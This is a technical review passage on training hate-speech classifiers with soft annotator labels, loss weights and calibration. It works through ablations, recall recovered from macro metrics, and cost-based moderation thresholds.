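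The data come from a version of the Measuring Hate Speech dataset without the "unclear" answers. The training set has 72,130 labels on 27,319 comments, and 38.0% of the labels are "hateful". The test set has 7,596 labels on 6,242 comments, and 2,196 of the labels (28.9%) are "hateful". No comment or annotator appears in both sets. The classifier has to predict each annotator's label, so recall is the share of "hateful" labels that it predicts correctly, rather than the share of majority-hateful comments that it identifies.

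Training has two stages. The first trains a text-only classifier based on BERTweet, a language model for tweets. If *y* is one annotator's label, *q* the comment's vote shares and *p* the predicted probabilities, the loss is

L = CE(y, p) + λ CE(q, p)

where CE is cross-entropy and λ is the soft-label weight, set to 0.5.

The second stage keeps the text-only classifier fixed and trains a small network to correct its logits, using the text and the annotator's demographic information. A "gate" between 0 and 1 controls the size of the correction:

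final logits = text-only logits + α × correction

α = σ((u − 0.55) / 0.08)

Here σ is the logistic function and *u* is the entropy of the text-only prediction, scaled to equal 1 for an even split. The gate is almost fully open at a score of 0.50, half open at about 0.13 or 0.87, and nearly closed at 0.05. Demographic information can therefore change uncertain predictions much more than confident ones. The second-stage loss also gives more weight to examples where the gate is open.

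The table shows the ablation results as percentages averaged over five runs. The version without the gate also lacks the extra weight on uncertain examples.

| Version | Accuracy | Macro precision | Macro recall | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.58 | 77.71 | 77.00 | 77.31 | 87.39 |
| Without the soft-label term | 81.64 | 77.87 | 76.70 | 77.19 | 87.35 |
| Without the gate-weighted loss | 81.54 | 77.88 | 76.25 | 76.87 | 87.43 |
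| Without the gate | 81.64 | 78.00 | 76.12 | 76.92 | 87.50 |

The paper's main results table lists the full system's macro recall as 77.70, which appears to be a misprint for 77.00. With the reported accuracy, a recall of 77.70 would imply a macro F1 of about 77.6, while 77.00 gives the reported 77.3.

### Recovering recall for the hateful class

Macro recall averages both classes, so it does not show directly how many "hateful" labels the classifier found. The class sizes make it possible to work this out. If R is recall for the hateful labels and S is recall for the others, then

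accuracy = (2,196R + 5,400S) / 7,596

macro recall = (R + S) / 2

Solving for R gives

R = (10,800 × macro recall − 7,596 × accuracy) / 3,204

The next table applies this formula to the ablation and to two simpler BERTweet classifiers from the same paper. One uses only the text, and the other receives demographic information as extra input tokens.

| Version | Recall for "hateful" | Correctly flagged | False alarms |
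|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.1% | 1,452 | 656 |
| Without the soft-label term | 65.0% | 1,427 | 626 |
| Without the gate-weighted loss | 63.7% | 1,399 | 605 |
| Without the gate | 63.0% | 1,384 | 583 |
| Text-only BERTweet | 67.8% | 1,489 | 751 |
| BERTweet with demographic tokens | 71.7% | 1,575 | 854 |

Adding the soft-label term produced about 25 more hits and 30 more false alarms. Slightly lowering the threshold would have had about the same effect. If a classifier is well calibrated, about half of the labels with scores just below 0.5 are "hateful", so flagging 55 more would add about 27 hits and 28 false alarms. Macro recall rises either way because the hateful class is smaller, so one extra hit offsets about 2.5 extra false alarms.

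The gate had a larger effect than the soft-label term, adding 68 hits and 73 false alarms. The full system therefore applied the "hateful" label more often than its own reduced versions, but still less often than both simpler classifiers, including ordinary BERTweet. With ToxDect-RoBERTa, the other language model in the paper, the same formula gives the full system a recall of 68.4%, slightly above the text-only version's 67.4%.

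The 1.2-point change in recall from the soft-label term is also only slightly larger than the test's standard error, which is about 1.0 percentage point for a recall of 66% on 2,196 hateful labels. A comparison on the same test labels is usually more precise than this standard error suggests, but Cai and Zafarani do not report how much the results varied between runs.

### Why the soft-label term changes so little

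The two terms in the text-only loss have the same target if the vote shares come from the training labels. Suppose that a comment has *m* training labels. As in any annotation-level training, their separate losses add up to *m* times the soft cross-entropy, so the total for the comment is

Σᵢ [CE(yᵢ, p) + λ CE(q, p)] = m CE(q, p) + λm CE(q, p) = (1 + λ) m CE(q, p)

The soft-label term therefore only multiplies the expected loss by 1 + λ, or 1.5 in this experiment. The multiplier is the same for every comment, so it doesn't change the best predictions. An ideal text-only classifier would be exactly as conservative with the term as without it.

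The term can still affect the path that training takes. A larger loss acts like a higher learning rate, although common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor. The term also reduces noise. For one label, the gradient is

(p − e_y) + λ(p − q)

where e_y has a 1 in the position of the annotator's label. The average gradient is 1 + λ times as large as before, but its variance is unchanged because *q* does not depend on which label came up. Relative to the squared size of the average gradient, the variance falls by a factor of (1 + λ)², or 2.25. Steadier training could explain a small improvement, but it gives no reason to expect higher recall in particular.

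The equation would no longer hold if *q* included votes from outside the training set, such as votes on the same comments from annotators set aside for testing. The soft-label term would then add information about the comment.

The version without the soft-label term is already a form of soft-label training. The ablation compares two weights on the same target and includes no classifier trained on majority labels, so it cannot show whether soft labels catch more hate speech than majority labels. Cai and Zafarani also suggest that soft labels help by giving the classifier smoother uncertainty estimates, but they report no calibration metric to test this.

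Results on their second dataset show how conservative annotation-level training can be. The dataset contains 1,500 Reddit comments, chosen because people were likely to disagree about them, with an average of 8.7 offensiveness ratings each. In the test set, 481 of 1,969 ratings count as "offensive". By the same calculation as before, the text-only BERTweet had a recall of 17%, with 82 hits and 101 false alarms. The full system reached 25%, with 120 hits and 96 false alarms.

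Here the system improved recall without raising more false alarms, which a lower threshold could not have done. The demographic correction is the likely cause, since adding demographic tokens alone gave a recall of 24%. A classifier trained on majority labels would not necessarily have found more than the text-only one, because majority labels make the positive class even rarer if most disputed comments lean towards "not offensive".

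### Toxicity labels from votes and from statistical models

The choice of soft label may matter more than the choice between soft and majority labels. In Wright and Augenstein's 2022 toxicity experiment, soft labels from two statistical models, Dawid–Skene and MACE, beat plain vote shares. The later version of the study, *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (2025), compared seven kinds of soft label using RoBERTa and ten random seeds, and confirmed this only for Dawid–Skene.

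As before, new annotators supplied the training labels and the original annotators supplied the test labels. The table shows the main results. GLAD is a third statistical model, which also estimates how difficult each comment is to label. The last column gives the log loss (lower is better) after temperature scaling using part of the test set.

| Training labels | Macro F1 | Log loss after scaling |
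|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 68.27 | 0.459 |
| Vote shares | 68.85 | 0.613 |
| Softmax over votes | 68.25 | 0.448 |
| Dawid–Skene | 71.06 | 0.472 |
| MACE | 63.97 | 0.467 |
| GLAD | 60.60 | 0.468 |
| Average of all seven soft labels | 68.09 | 0.440 |

Training on vote shares and training on majority labels gave almost the same F1. The difference was 0.6 points, which is comparable to the standard deviation across seeds (0.55 for vote shares and 1.16 for majority labels). Dawid–Skene did significantly better than every other method, while MACE and GLAD did significantly worse. For subjective tasks, Wright and Augenstein advise against methods that estimate annotators' skill or each comment's difficulty. They make an exception for Dawid–Skene, although it also estimates each annotator's error rates.

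Dawid–Skene's advantage does not come from more accurate training labels. Its most probable label agreed with the original annotators on 75.6% of comments, the lowest rate of any method, compared with 78.4% for vote shares. Training on Dawid–Skene labels might have changed how many comments the classifier called toxic, which can raise macro F1 when one class is rarer. Macro F1 alone does not show whether this happened, because it does not separate missed toxic comments from false alarms.

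The classifiers trained on vote shares had surprisingly poor log loss. Its standard deviation across seeds was 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for classifiers trained on majority labels, so a few bad runs may have raised the average. Averaging all seven soft labels gave the best log loss but slightly lowered F1.

### Direct comparisons with majority labels

The closest comparison on hate speech is Muhumuza and colleagues' experiment on HateXplain. In the test set, all but one annotator labelled 300 of the posts "hate speech". The classifier trained on majority labels classified 74.3% of these posts correctly and the one trained on soft labels 73.0%, a difference of about four posts, which was not significant.

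These figures leave out the posts that all three annotators called hate speech, for which soft and majority labels are identical. Overall accuracy was the same for both methods, but recall could still differ, as the example at the start of this section shows. With three labels, the classifier chooses the most probable one instead of applying a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it can label a hateful post correctly at a lower probability if the rest is divided between the other two labels.

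The results for severe comments in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* give more reason to worry about recall. By majority label, 487 comments were severe. After calibration, the vote-trained classifier labeled about 334 comments severe, and its majority-trained counterpart labeled about 420. Even if all of these labels were correct, the vote-trained classifier would have found only about 69% of the severe comments, compared with 86% for its counterpart.

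We can roughly estimate actual recall from these counts and the two classifiers' F1 scores for the severe class, 0.675 and 0.663. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of flagged and truly severe comments. The vote-trained classifier therefore had about 277 hits and the twin about 301, or a recall of 57% and 62%. The researchers measured F1 before calibrating, so the estimate assumes that calibration did not change it. They report that calibration rarely changed a comment's most probable label.

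On these figures, the vote-trained classifier missed about 24 more severe comments, but 83% of its "severe" predictions were correct, compared with 72% for the other classifier. The two classifiers gave different labels to 19% of all comments, but only 2% of comments were labelled "severe" by one and not the other. A platform could catch some of the missed comments by choosing a lower threshold for the probability of "severe" and flagging every comment above it.

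Other comparisons report only combined metrics, such as accuracy and macro F1, which don't show whether a weaker model missed offensive comments or flagged too many harmless ones. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, macro F1 on HateXplain changed by less than two points when the two main methods were trained on soft labels instead of majority labels. On the Portuguese dataset, one soft-label version of Masked Rationale Prediction fell from 0.902 to 0.697, while another, trained with squared error, rose to 0.918. Each result comes from a single random seed.

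## Loss weights and the trade-off with accuracy and AUC

Developers often weight the training loss to mix soft labels with majority labels, to count hateful comments more because they are rare, or to count disputed comments less. A weight can change the score that minimises the loss, and therefore what the score means. The table gives this score for six losses. The two middle columns are for a classifier that can recognise the comment, and the last column is for one that cannot tell ten comments apart.

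| Loss | Two of three votes for "hateful" | One of three votes for "hateful" | Ten similar comments, three unanimously hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Soft labels | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Equal mix of majority and soft labels | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Soft labels, "hateful" class weight of 3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Majority labels, agreement weights | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
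| Soft labels, focal loss (γ = 2) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

In these examples, only the class weight moves a score across 0.5, so the other losses change the classifier's confidence but not its decisions at that threshold.

### Mixing majority and soft labels

If *m* is the majority label, written as 1 or 0, and *q* is the vote share, a mixed loss has the form

(1 − α) CE(m, p) + α CE(q, p)

where CE is cross-entropy and α is the share of the loss that uses soft labels. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms combine into a single cross-entropy with the target

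(1 − α)m + αq

With α at 0.5, a two-to-one vote has a target of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83. Some papers leave the first term unweighted and multiply the second by a soft-label weight λ. This is the same loss up to a constant factor, with α = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.5 gives a target of 0.89. If the first term uses individual annotators' labels, as in Cai and Zafarani's system, both terms have the same average target and λ only changes the size of the loss.

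A mixed score is harder to interpret than either of its parts. If 70% of people would call a comment hateful, an equal mix of the two losses with panels of three annotators gives a score of 0.74. The right score is 0.70 for predicting individual votes and 0.78 for predicting the majority label. The error is small, and calibration after training can correct it for either purpose.

A network with two outputs avoids the compromise. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version in which one output predicts the hard label, the other predicts the soft label, and training minimises the sum of their losses. The first output's loss is still lowest when it predicts the hard label, so the soft labels can affect that output only through the layers that both outputs share.

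Fornaciari's team tested this on tagging parts of speech and on deciding whether a proposed stem belongs to a word. Over ten runs, accuracy rose from 85.7% to as much as 86.8% on tagging and from 73.6% to as much as 77.1% on stemming. Accuracy also rose when the hard labels were majority votes from the same annotations, so the gain did not depend on the soft labels coming from a different source. On stemming, however, F1 fell in five of six comparisons. This can happen when a classifier improves on the common class but gets worse on the rare one, which would be a serious fault in hate speech detection. The study did not measure calibration.

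Kurniawan and colleagues compared 13 alternatives to majority labels, including a similar two-output design. That design ranked seventh on average across datasets, models and metrics, while annotation-level training and plain soft labels took the first two places. They also asked 18 lawyers to choose between pairs of predictions about which areas of law applied to a client's problem. The lawyers rated the two-output design slightly above soft labels with the smaller language model (0.098 against 0.095) and slightly below with the larger one (0.117 against 0.130). In that study, adding majority labels seems to have brought little benefit and done little harm.

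### Giving the hateful class more weight

A class weight *w* multiplies the part of the loss that concerns the "hateful" label. For comments with an average vote share of *q*, the loss is

−wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting its derivative to zero gives wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the best score is therefore

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a vote share of 0.3 and a weight of 3, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. The weight multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by *w*, which adds log *w* to the log-odds of every comment. Making *w* copies of each hateful comment has the same effect when the labels are hard.

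The classifier now flags every comment with a vote share above 1/(1 + w), which is 0.25 here, so recall and false alarms both rise. Lowering the threshold of an unweighted classifier from 0.5 to 0.25 would lead to the same decisions. But the weighted scores no longer match the votes, since only 30% of annotators object to comments that score 0.56.

The distortion can be large when hate speech is rare. Developers often set *w* to the ratio of negative to positive examples, which is about 110 if 0.9% of comments are attacks. A comment with the average 0.9% chance of being an attack then scores 0.50, more than 55 times the true probability.

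Medical researchers face the same problem when they predict rare diseases, and *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examines it. The literature review in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* concludes that oversampling and undersampling can badly distort predicted probabilities without improving AUC much. It adds that moving the threshold sometimes improves classification just as much without harming calibration.

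In theory, a developer can undo the shift with

q = p / (p + w(1 − p))

which turns 0.56 back into 0.30. Trained networks don't follow the formula so neatly. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) tested a pneumonia classifier with weights equivalent to 1, 9 and 99. According to *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026), that study found that inverting the formula fails on a trained classifier. One likely reason is that a flexible network can almost memorise its training examples. The best score for an example with the hard label 1 is 1 whatever its weight, so the actual shift may be much smaller than log *w*. Measuring the shift on held-out comments is safer than calculating it.

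Soft labels make the effect of a class weight more predictable in one respect, because disputed comments keep targets between 0 and 1 even if the network recognises them. They also make the effect stronger. A weight of 3 on the hateful class raises the target for a comment with one hateful vote in three from 0.33 to 0.60, so the classifier learns to flag comments that most annotators accept.

A developer can avoid this by weighting whole comments instead, multiplying the entire loss of any comment that a majority of annotators labelled hateful. The target for a comment that the classifier can distinguish from others is then still its vote share. The weight matters only when the classifier cannot tell majority-hateful comments from the rest. Suppose it cannot distinguish between the comments in a group, where half have a two-to-one vote for "hateful" and half were found harmless by every annotator.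 Plain soft labels lead to a score of 0.33 for the group, a class weight of 3 leads to 0.60, and a comment weight of 3 leads to 0.50.

### A mixed loss with class weights

*BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila, 2026) used both kinds of weight in a competition on sexist memes. Six people labelled each of the 3,984 training memes as not sexist, directly sexist or "judgemental", a class for implicit or ironic sexism. The loss was 0.7 times the KL divergence from the vote shares plus 0.3 times the cross-entropy on hard labels, with class weights of 0.482, 0.572 and 1.946.

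The published formula gives a meme with four "judgemental" votes and one vote for each other class a target of 0.82 for "judgemental", up from a vote share of 0.67. If the four votes are for "direct" instead, the target for "direct" is only 0.73. The researchers compared the losses on validation data using two versions of ICM, a metric that penalises confusing sexist memes with harmless ones more than confusing the two kinds of sexism. Higher scores are better on both versions.

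| Loss | Soft ICM (against votes) | Hard ICM | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0.348 |
| KL divergence only | 0.312 | 0.310 | 0.294 |
| Both | 0.315 | 0.321 | 0.354 |

Munisamy and colleagues conclude that KL divergence improves soft metrics and cross-entropy improves hard-label accuracy. The table clearly supports the first claim, but only macro F1 supports the second, since KL divergence alone also did better than cross-entropy on the hard version of ICM. Combining the two losses gave the best results on all three metrics, but by small margins and on a single split with 598 validation memes.

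Apart from the difference in labels, cross-entropy training used class weights and excluded the 835 memes without a majority label, while KL divergence training used no class weights and included every meme. The class weights alone might explain why cross-entropy had the higher macro F1.

Even with the largest weight, the rare class "judgemental" had an F1 of only 0.071 in the chosen classifier, which implies that the classifier found at most about four of some 67 such memes. A text-only classifier probably cannot recognise much of this irony, and no loss weight can supply the missing information. The chosen classifier's scores were also underconfident, and a temperature of 0.7 reduced the ECE from 0.185 to 0.118.

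### Weighting comments by agreement

Agreement weighting keeps the majority label and typically weights each comment by the majority's share of the votes. The weights change the best score only when the classifier cannot tell clear comments from disputed ones. In the group of similar comments above, half had two hateful votes in three and the rest had none. Majority labels give this group a score of 0.50, agreement weights reduce it to 0.40, and training only on unanimous comments reduces it to zero.

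Weighting the loss by annotator agreement can lower recall if annotators disagree more about hateful comments than about harmless ones. Removing disputed comments is even riskier. Annotators disagreed about every misogynistic post in the Reddit test set that Yin and colleagues used, so removing disputed posts from a similar training set would leave it with no positive examples.

The evidence for agreement weighting is also weak. Jamison and Gurevych (2015) tested both weighting and filtering on language tasks. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022), in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, say the study found that only filtering improved results, while Fornaciari and colleagues say it found that neither method helped consistently. Kurniawan and colleagues tested two schemes that give a comment more weight if its annotators usually side with the majority. The schemes ranked ninth and tenth of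 the 13 alternatives.

### Focal loss and other reshaped losses

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the weight of examples that the classifier gets right. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct label and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, an example counts for 1% of its usual loss when *p* is 0.9 and 25% when *p* is 0.5.

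This changes the best score as well. For similar comments with a vote share of *q*, the loss is

−q(1 − p)² log p − (1 − q)p² log(1 − p)

and solving for its minimum numerically gives 0.42 for a vote share of 0.3, 0.31 for 0.1 and 0.69 for 0.9. The scores stay on the same side of 0.5 but are much too close to it. At Talk's default threshold of 0.8, an ideal classifier trained this way would flag a comment only if about 98% of people found it hateful.

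Focal loss can nevertheless improve the calibration of real networks, because they are usually overconfident and its bias toward underconfidence partly offsets this. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) cites research by Mukhoti and colleagues in which focal loss led to less certain predictions and much smaller logits than cross-entropy. Soft labels already reduce overconfidence, so adding focal loss to them would probably make the classifier underconfident.

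Training directly on an evaluation metric can cause worse problems. One loss in Kurniawan and colleagues' comparison is based on soft accuracy, which with two labels equals 1 − |p − q|. For comments that the classifier cannot tell apart, the best score under this loss is the median vote share, not the mean. If most of these comments have no hateful votes, the median is zero. On the Brexit tweets, where hate speech is rare, one classifier trained this way gave every test tweet a score of zero. A macro-averaged version of the loss, which weights both classes equally, avoided this.

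### Learning the weights from trusted labels

In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) train a second network to weight each annotator's label, rather than choosing the weights in advance. The weights depend on the comment and add up to 1. With equal weights, a two-to-one vote gives the usual soft label of 0.67. If the network assigns 0.2 to each of the two majority labels and 0.6 to the dissenter's, the soft label becomes 0.40.

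Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier takes a trial step using the current soft labels, and the researchers measure its loss on a small set of comments with trusted labels. They group these comments by topic and true label, then adjust the annotator weights to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest. The classifier then takes its actual step using the new soft labels.

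The researchers tested this on HateXplain and on 28,194 chatbot responses. Three people and three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2) labelled each response. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training labels | HateXplain, average of groups | HateXplain, worst group | Responses, average of groups | Responses, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous examples only | 70.0 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 61.3 |
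| Majority labels | 71.4 | 65.0 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Vote shares | 74.3 | 68.8 | 85.5 | 62.6 |
| Learned weights | 79.2 | 72.5 | 89.8 | 77.8 |

These figures are more informative about recall than ordinary accuracy is, because every example in a group has the same true label. Accuracy in a group of toxic posts is therefore the recall for that topic, so recall on HateXplain with learned weights was at least 72.5% for every topic. Plain vote shares also did better than majority labels in all four columns, although the gap for the worst group of responses was smaller than the variation between runs.

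Some of the improvement from learned weights comes from the trusted labels. A classifier trained only on the 1,000 trusted responses, with the same focus on the worst group, reached an average accuracy of 85.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 67.1%. It did better than majority labels on the full dataset and about as well as vote shares. On HateXplain, learning the weights took about 1.6 times as much computing time as using vote shares.

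Cheng and Yu's team did not report calibration. A learned soft label estimates what the trusted labels would be, so a classifier trained on it no longer predicts what fraction of people would object. Predicting the trusted labels may be better for a platform with a written policy and some expert labels.

### Why AUC can stay the same

AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks comments. Suppose a share *r* of people would call a comment hateful and the classifier can determine *r*. Under every loss in this section's first table, the score that minimises the expected loss rises with *r*, so ideal classifiers trained with different losses would rank the comments identically and have the same AUC. Their calibration and their recall at a fixed threshold could still differ widely.

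Soft and majority labels can lead to different rankings when the classifier can't tell some comments apart. Suppose it can't distinguish between the comments within group X or within group Y. Each annotator has a 60% chance of objecting to any comment in X, while Y is a mix of 65% unanimously hateful comments and 35% unanimously harmless ones. Training on soft labels gives comments in X a score of 0.60 and those in Y a score of 0.65. With panels of nine annotators, training on majority labels raises the score for X to 0.73 and leaves Y at 0.65, so X now ranks above Y.

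Sixty percent of people find each comment in X hateful, so most panels lean towards "hateful", while panels reach a hateful majority on only 65% of the comments in Y.

When majority labels are also the test labels, the reversed order gives the higher AUC. Ranking comments by the probability of the test label gives the highest possible AUC, so with unlimited data no other training target could beat majority labels on this metric. Soft labels can still improve AUC when data are limited, because they contain more information per comment. Votes of ten to zero and six to four produce the same majority label, but the difference between them can help a classifier learn which words make a comment worse.

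An early comparison by Wulczyn and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained simple classifiers on the Wikipedia personal attacks data, using either single words and word pairs or short character sequences. They measured AUC against majority labels. They also used Spearman correlation to measure how well the ranking of comments by classifier score agreed with the ranking by vote share. The table multiplies both measures by 100.

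| Classifier | AUC, majority labels | AUC, soft labels | Spearman, majority labels | Spearman, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

The rank correlation improved far more than AUC did, by 7 to 12 points. AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks attacks above non-attacks, so it doesn't measure the order among non-attacks, such as whether a comment with four votes in ten ranks above one with none. About 88% of the comments are non-attacks, and the rank correlation depends heavily on their order. The researchers tuned and tested the classifiers on the same development set, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

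In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) repeated the tuning on separate held-out comments, and it again favoured soft labels for both personal attacks and toxicity. They did not publish the corresponding scores for majority labels. On the attacks test set, the tuned classifier had an AUC of 96.71 and a recurrent neural network had an AUC of 97.71. Using the better model therefore improved AUC by one point, about as much as the largest gain from soft labels.

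With far more data, the gain almost disappears. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag trained BERT on about 380,000 tweets, typically with five votes each, to find "marginally abusive" posts. Soft labels raised AUC from 0.9829 to 0.9836 and the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when positives are rare, from 0.6811 to 0.6832. Training on 80% of the data gave similar results to training on the full set, so extra information from the votes had little left to improve.

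### Setting a threshold from costs

These results suggest deciding separately how to train the classifier, how to calibrate its scores, and which comments to flag. A developer who has the individual votes can start by training on vote shares without class weights and keep the version with the lowest soft cross-entropy on held-out comments. If the developer adds class weights to make training more stable, calibrating the scores afterwards can remove most of the weights' effect on them.

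The next step is to calibrate the scores on annotator votes for comments not used in training. Platt scaling can correct the shift in scores caused by class weighting. Temperature scaling is not enough, because it leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged. The calibration comments should reflect what the platform receives. In the Wikipedia dataset, 11.7% of comments are attacks, compared with 0.9% in a random sample, so the odds of an attack are about 15 times too high. If hate speech is too rare for a random sample to be practical, the developer can add high-scoring comments and weight them down to their true frequency.

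The threshold then follows from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Leaving a comment up has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. A class weight of 4 with a threshold of 0.5 would ideally lead to the same decisions, but the developer would have to retrain the classifier whenever the costs changed.

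In the formula, *p* must be the probability that a post is hateful by the platform's definition. If the harm grows with the number of people who object, the predicted vote share can be used as *p*. If the platform follows the majority of a panel of three, a 0.20 probability of a hateful majority corresponds to a vote share of 0.29, so a classifier that predicts vote shares needs a threshold of 0.29.

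The ten example comments from the first section show the effect of the threshold. Misses have a loss weight of 4 and false alarms a weight of 1, and a comment counts as hateful if most of its annotators labeled it hateful.

| Classifier | Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
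| B, after temperature scaling | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For classifier A, the lower threshold raises recall from 0.67 to 1.00 and reduces the cost, although accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70. For classifier B, the lower threshold has no effect until temperature scaling raises the missed comment's score from 0.03 to 0.21. Classifier B's final cost is lower than classifier A's only by luck, because there are only ten comments and the temperature was fitted to them. Both classifiers rank the comments identically, and a threshold of 0.35 would have given classifier A a cost of 1 too.

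A platform with moderators can use two thresholds and send them the comments in between. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 0.25 on the same scale and moderators are always right. Leaving a comment up has a lower expected loss than a review if 4*p* is below 0.25, and removing it automatically has a lower expected loss than a review if 1 − *p* is below 0.25. Moderators would then see the comments that score between about 0.06 and 0.75.

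Moderators may find it hard to say how much each kind of error matters. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that moderators were baffled when asked to set thresholds, but could easily say what percentage of comments they had time to check. They therefore fixed that percentage and searched for the acceptance and rejection thresholds that gave the best precision, giving more weight to accepted comments because moderators worried more about missing abuse. On 1,500 comments from a Greek sports site, with moderators checking half, 96% of the automatically accepted comments were acceptable and 88% of the automatically rejected ones deserved rejection. When moderators checked none, the figures fell to 92% and 48%.
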